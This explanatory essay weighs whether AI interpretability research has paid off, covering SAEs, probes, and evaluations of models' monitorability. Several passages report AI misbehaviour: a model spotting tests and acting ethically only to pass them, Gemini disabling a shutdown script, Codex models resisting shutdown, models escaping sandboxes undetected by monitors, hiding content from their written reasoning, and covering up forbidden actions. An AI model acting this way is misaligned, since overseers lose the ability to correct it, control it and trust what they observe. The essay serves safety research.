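In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It tested so many places that some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites this as a warning to interpretability researchers, who hope to build an MRI for AI, and proposes a statistical remedy.

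Researchers would apply their method to the trained network and to B randomised copies. If m of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means that random weights would rarely produce such a good score. Twenty copies can give a p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained network, since 1/21 is about 0.048. Many of these comparisons take little compute, because researchers can randomise a finished model without training another.

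The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Probes on every layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Probes on the trained model's final layers did beat those on the randomised layers, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what was in its embeddings.

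These results are a problem for both sides of the dispute. Representation engineers find their directions much as people train probes, by comparing activations for different kinds of text. An honesty direction could pick up a difference in wording that even a random network's activations would preserve. Top-down methods therefore need to be tested on random networks, just as dictionaries of latents do.

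### How far the problem reaches

The claim that current methods mislead is well supported for automatic descriptions and for the average scores researchers use to vouch for them. The experiments cover many layers and several models, and critics of Heap and colleagues mostly accepted the results but disputed their significance. The same caution applies to Goodfire's neuron descriptions, because their 95 per cent success rate came from a similar test.

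Tests on random networks provide weaker evidence against experiments that change a network and observe its behaviour. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from chat models, and the models stopped refusing harmful requests. A randomised network could not reproduce this result because it does not refuse requests to begin with. A suitable comparison is to remove random directions from the same trained model.

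Even such experiments can support more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If one part is switched off, the other still gives the right output. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit could therefore report one containing only A or only B, and either would pass the usual test. The circuit containing only B fails when A is set to 1 and the input is 0, because it still predicts 0 while the real network outputs 1.

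In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal a second route to a behaviour. If a dangerous behaviour had two routes, a developer who had found only one could remove that route and the behaviour would continue through the other.

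## Whether the results have repaid the investment

An accurate explanation can still be a poor investment if it takes months to produce and nobody can use it. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Judging that claim requires estimates of what the field has cost and achieved.

### What the field has cost

The staff figures are rough. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers apply simple interpretability tools to specific safety problems. This estimate excludes attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, the work that Hendrycks and Hiscott object to most. The figure of "tens of millions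 of dollars" in Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* comes from a passing remark rather than an accounting.

The number of weights in a set of SAEs gives a sense of the computing involved. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304-dimensional activations, so the encoder and decoder of an SAE with 70,000 latents contain 2 × 2,304 × 70,000 ≈ 320 million weights. One such SAE for each of the model's 26 layers would bring the total to more than 8 billion, about three times as many as in the model itself.

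The largest part of the investment may be the other work that these researchers gave up to do interpretability. Nobody can directly observe what that work would have achieved, so any judgment about whether the results justify the investment is partly a guess.

### Early returns

Hendrycks and Hiscott give one example in which both the effort and the result are fairly clear. In 2023, DeepMind researchers applied interpretability methods to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, they identified a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance, so other parts of the network must also have been involved.

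That is a poor return if the aim was to explain Chinchilla, but a better one if it was to find out whether circuit analysis works on large models, because the answer was useful, though discouraging. Such work may also take less human labour now. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind count AI agents' ability to carry out some of these investigations as one of the field's successes.

The early returns look better if they include improvements to the models themselves. Potts notes that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method to find an image classifier that beat its rivals. Researchers later discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, which led to better designs for another type of model. It is therefore wrong to call the returns "roughly nonexistent" if all of them count. But these results made models more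 capable, which safety funders are not paying for and which may even work against their goals.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from SAEs. One test was to detect harmful intent in what users write. A simple probe does this with a weighted sum of the activations x, and an SAE probe does it with a weighted sum of the latents z:

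simple probe: score = w · x + c

SAE probe: score = w · z + c

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset c. The researchers hoped that a probe using a few meaningful latents would not depend on superficial quirks of the training examples and so would perform better on unfamiliar inputs. It mostly did not, and the SAEs did worse than a simple baseline. This is less surprising in hindsight, because an SAE computes its latents from the activations. The latents cannot contain information that the activations lack, and an imperfect SAE loses some of what was there.

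Hendrycks and Hiscott describe DeepMind's response differently in the two online versions of their essay. On the website, they write that the researchers were giving lower priority to SAEs. In the newsletter, they write that DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. DeepMind's own account supports the website version.

That account is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in December 2025. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged their progress by how accurately an SAE of a given sparsity reproduced the activations. They now consider this a tactical mistake, because nobody knew what a smaller but non-zero reconstruction error meant for practical use. They learned far more from proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a real safety goal. SAEs also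 did poorly on one such task, making models unlearn information. In another team's work, SAEs seemed better than the alternative at detecting personal information, but did worse when all the text was in English.

These tests suit simple probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for finding things researchers were not looking for. For instance, researchers used SAEs to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. The team cut back its SAE research because the method did not seem useful enough to justify "the field's levels of investment".

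A reader who replied to Hendrycks and Hiscott under the newsletter version thought researchers had been using SAEs wrongly. The reader's team had studied a small Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. They removed the 15 features specific to the fine-tuning one at a time, and in 13 cases the model's predictions barely changed. But they also found five clusters of features that tended to be active together, and removing three of these clusters each had two to seven times the effect of removing the strongest single feature. Removing several features often does more than removing one, so the natural comparison is with random groups of the same size.

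### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best evidence of a return came a few months after the essay. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. Nanda and colleagues write that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic used a single pair of prompts to find a direction in Sonnet 4.5's activations for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

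This is a real safety result on a commercial model. The usual tests had stopped working, and changing the activations made them informative again. More realistic tests, the obvious alternative, are hard to write when the model can recognise text written by an AI.

The 8 per cent estimate is still uncertain. Steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because if the direction contains concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it would have caused some of the misbehaviour the team measured. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened but call it an important possibility to check. They also consider today's alignment tests highly contrived.

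It is also unclear which research programme deserves the credit. SAEs did no better than the direction from one pair of prompts, although a year earlier the DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. The prompt-pair method is close to the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and the researchers did not need to understand how the model recognised a test. Nanda and colleagues do not count the work as mechanistic interpretability, but they think interpretability researchers were the best people to do it because they had learned to work with a model's internals.

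The audit therefore shows little return if the money was meant to produce explanations of neural networks, but a substantial one if it was meant to produce a group of people who know how to work inside a model when other methods fail. But a funder who wanted only those skills could have paid for them more directly, without years of work on large dictionaries.

### Finding a planted goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested understanding more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Amodei offered a similar exercise as evidence for interpretability. SAEs helped extract the goal, which fits DeepMind's view that SAEs are best at finding the unexpected.

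However, the auditors had access to a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant the goal. These were a small fraction of the data but were obviously suspicious. Nanda and colleagues point out that some successful solutions amounted to an elaborate search for odd documents. If a goal emerged from ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find. The exercise is better evidence that interpretability tools can search training data than that they can discover an unknown goal inside a model.

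A fairer test would give one group the model's internals and another only its outputs, and give neither the incriminating documents. It would also record the hours each group spent, since the dispute is about cost as well as success.

### Average and marginal returns

A funder deciding where to send the next researcher needs to know how much one more person would add, but past results show only the field's average return.

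Suppose a hundred interpretability researchers find 40 serious faults a year, an average of 0.4 each, and 110 would find 41. The ten newcomers would then add only 0.1 each. If the same ten would find two extra faults a year by adversarial testing, or 0.2 each, a funder should assign them to testing, even though the existing interpretability researchers find twice as many per person.

A field that has found almost nothing can still be a good place for ten more people if earlier researchers have built the tools they need, or if other methods are about to fail. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that interpretability's track record should determine how much attention it gets, which relies on past results to predict future ones. That is reasonable if nothing important has changed.

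Nanda and colleagues think the next interpretability researcher will probably do more good by working on a proxy task relevant to safety than by trying to reverse-engineer a network. They still want reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, and they find it "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people are doing it. If the leaders of a large interpretability team find this hard to judge, outsiders should be cautious about claiming that reverse-engineering is over-funded.

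In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda also defends continued investment in interpretability, though he does not expect it to be highly reliable. He argues that it would be worth funding if it made the powerful systems that precede superintelligence safer, even if it did nothing for superintelligence itself. He thinks it belongs in a portfolio of safeguards. This argument is strongest if interpretability fails in different cases from the other safeguards. Two monitors that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same attacks.

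### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

Hendrycks thanked Nanda in a comment under DeepMind's post, remarking that most people change course quietly. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and criticised the safety community for a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. He can point to his 2021 list of research priorities, which left out interpretability. But a disappointing result does not show that the attempt was a mistake, because a project with a one-in-ten chance of success can be worth trying even though it will usually fail.

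Richard Ngo argued in response that asking researchers to plan for results within ten years steers them away from basic science. He repeated his view that nobody can foresee the uses of such science, this time citing Newton and Darwin. Later in the discussion he said that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Rohin Shah, who leads AI safety work at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from the incremental approaches Ngo was criticising.

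Nanda and colleagues had anticipated Ngo's objection in the post. They accept that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration and that some of the field should pursue it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. But they expect too much of it to be done, because many researchers enjoy it most. They recommend exploring for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then looking for a task that the new insight helps with. They think researchers who don't find one may continue, but should decide to do so deliberately.

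Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for a funding policy, because we remember the curious people whose ideas worked and forget the rest. Ngo's argument is stronger as a warning about what proxy tasks leave out. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also warns that a tool can give useful answers about a model's activations without explaining how the model works. Such a tool might fail on a new model, and the people relying on it might not know why.

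Four days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, says the ambitious side seeks a full bottom-up understanding of neural networks. It credits the pragmatic side with recognising that research must engage with actual behaviour and data, but says both sides are missing something. The two sides could agree on a test, because Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if it did better on an important task.

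### When written reasoning becomes a weaker guide

Much of the case against spending heavily on interpretability depends on having a cheaper alternative, and reading a model's written reasoning has been a good one. DeepMind researchers used it to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through a series of maths problems. The written reasoning suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations. In later tests by Palisade, a research group, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the same clarification.

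This method works only if models write down the reasoning that matters. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, describes the usual safeguard as one AI system reviewing another's actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this safeguard relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

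*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, states that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

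AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15 per cent. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

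A day after AISI published its findings, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had changed direction too. The team's main goal had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of models' cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as one motive for the change, and wants better monitors that read activations directly. Another motive is the need to investigate real incidents in which AI systems have attacked people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

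Anthropic's change supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about full reverse-engineering as a near-term safety plan, but it weakens their case for scaling the field down. If a model solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything, reading its reasoning will not reveal how it did so. Its activations then become more valuable evidence, though that does not mean anyone can read them well enough. 80,000 Hours quotes Nanda calling probes a "really boring technique" that works, but a probe needs examples of what it is supposed to detect, and examples of a model secretly pursuing a goal that nobody planted are hard to get. Methods that work without such examples may therefore be more useful now than when DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs.
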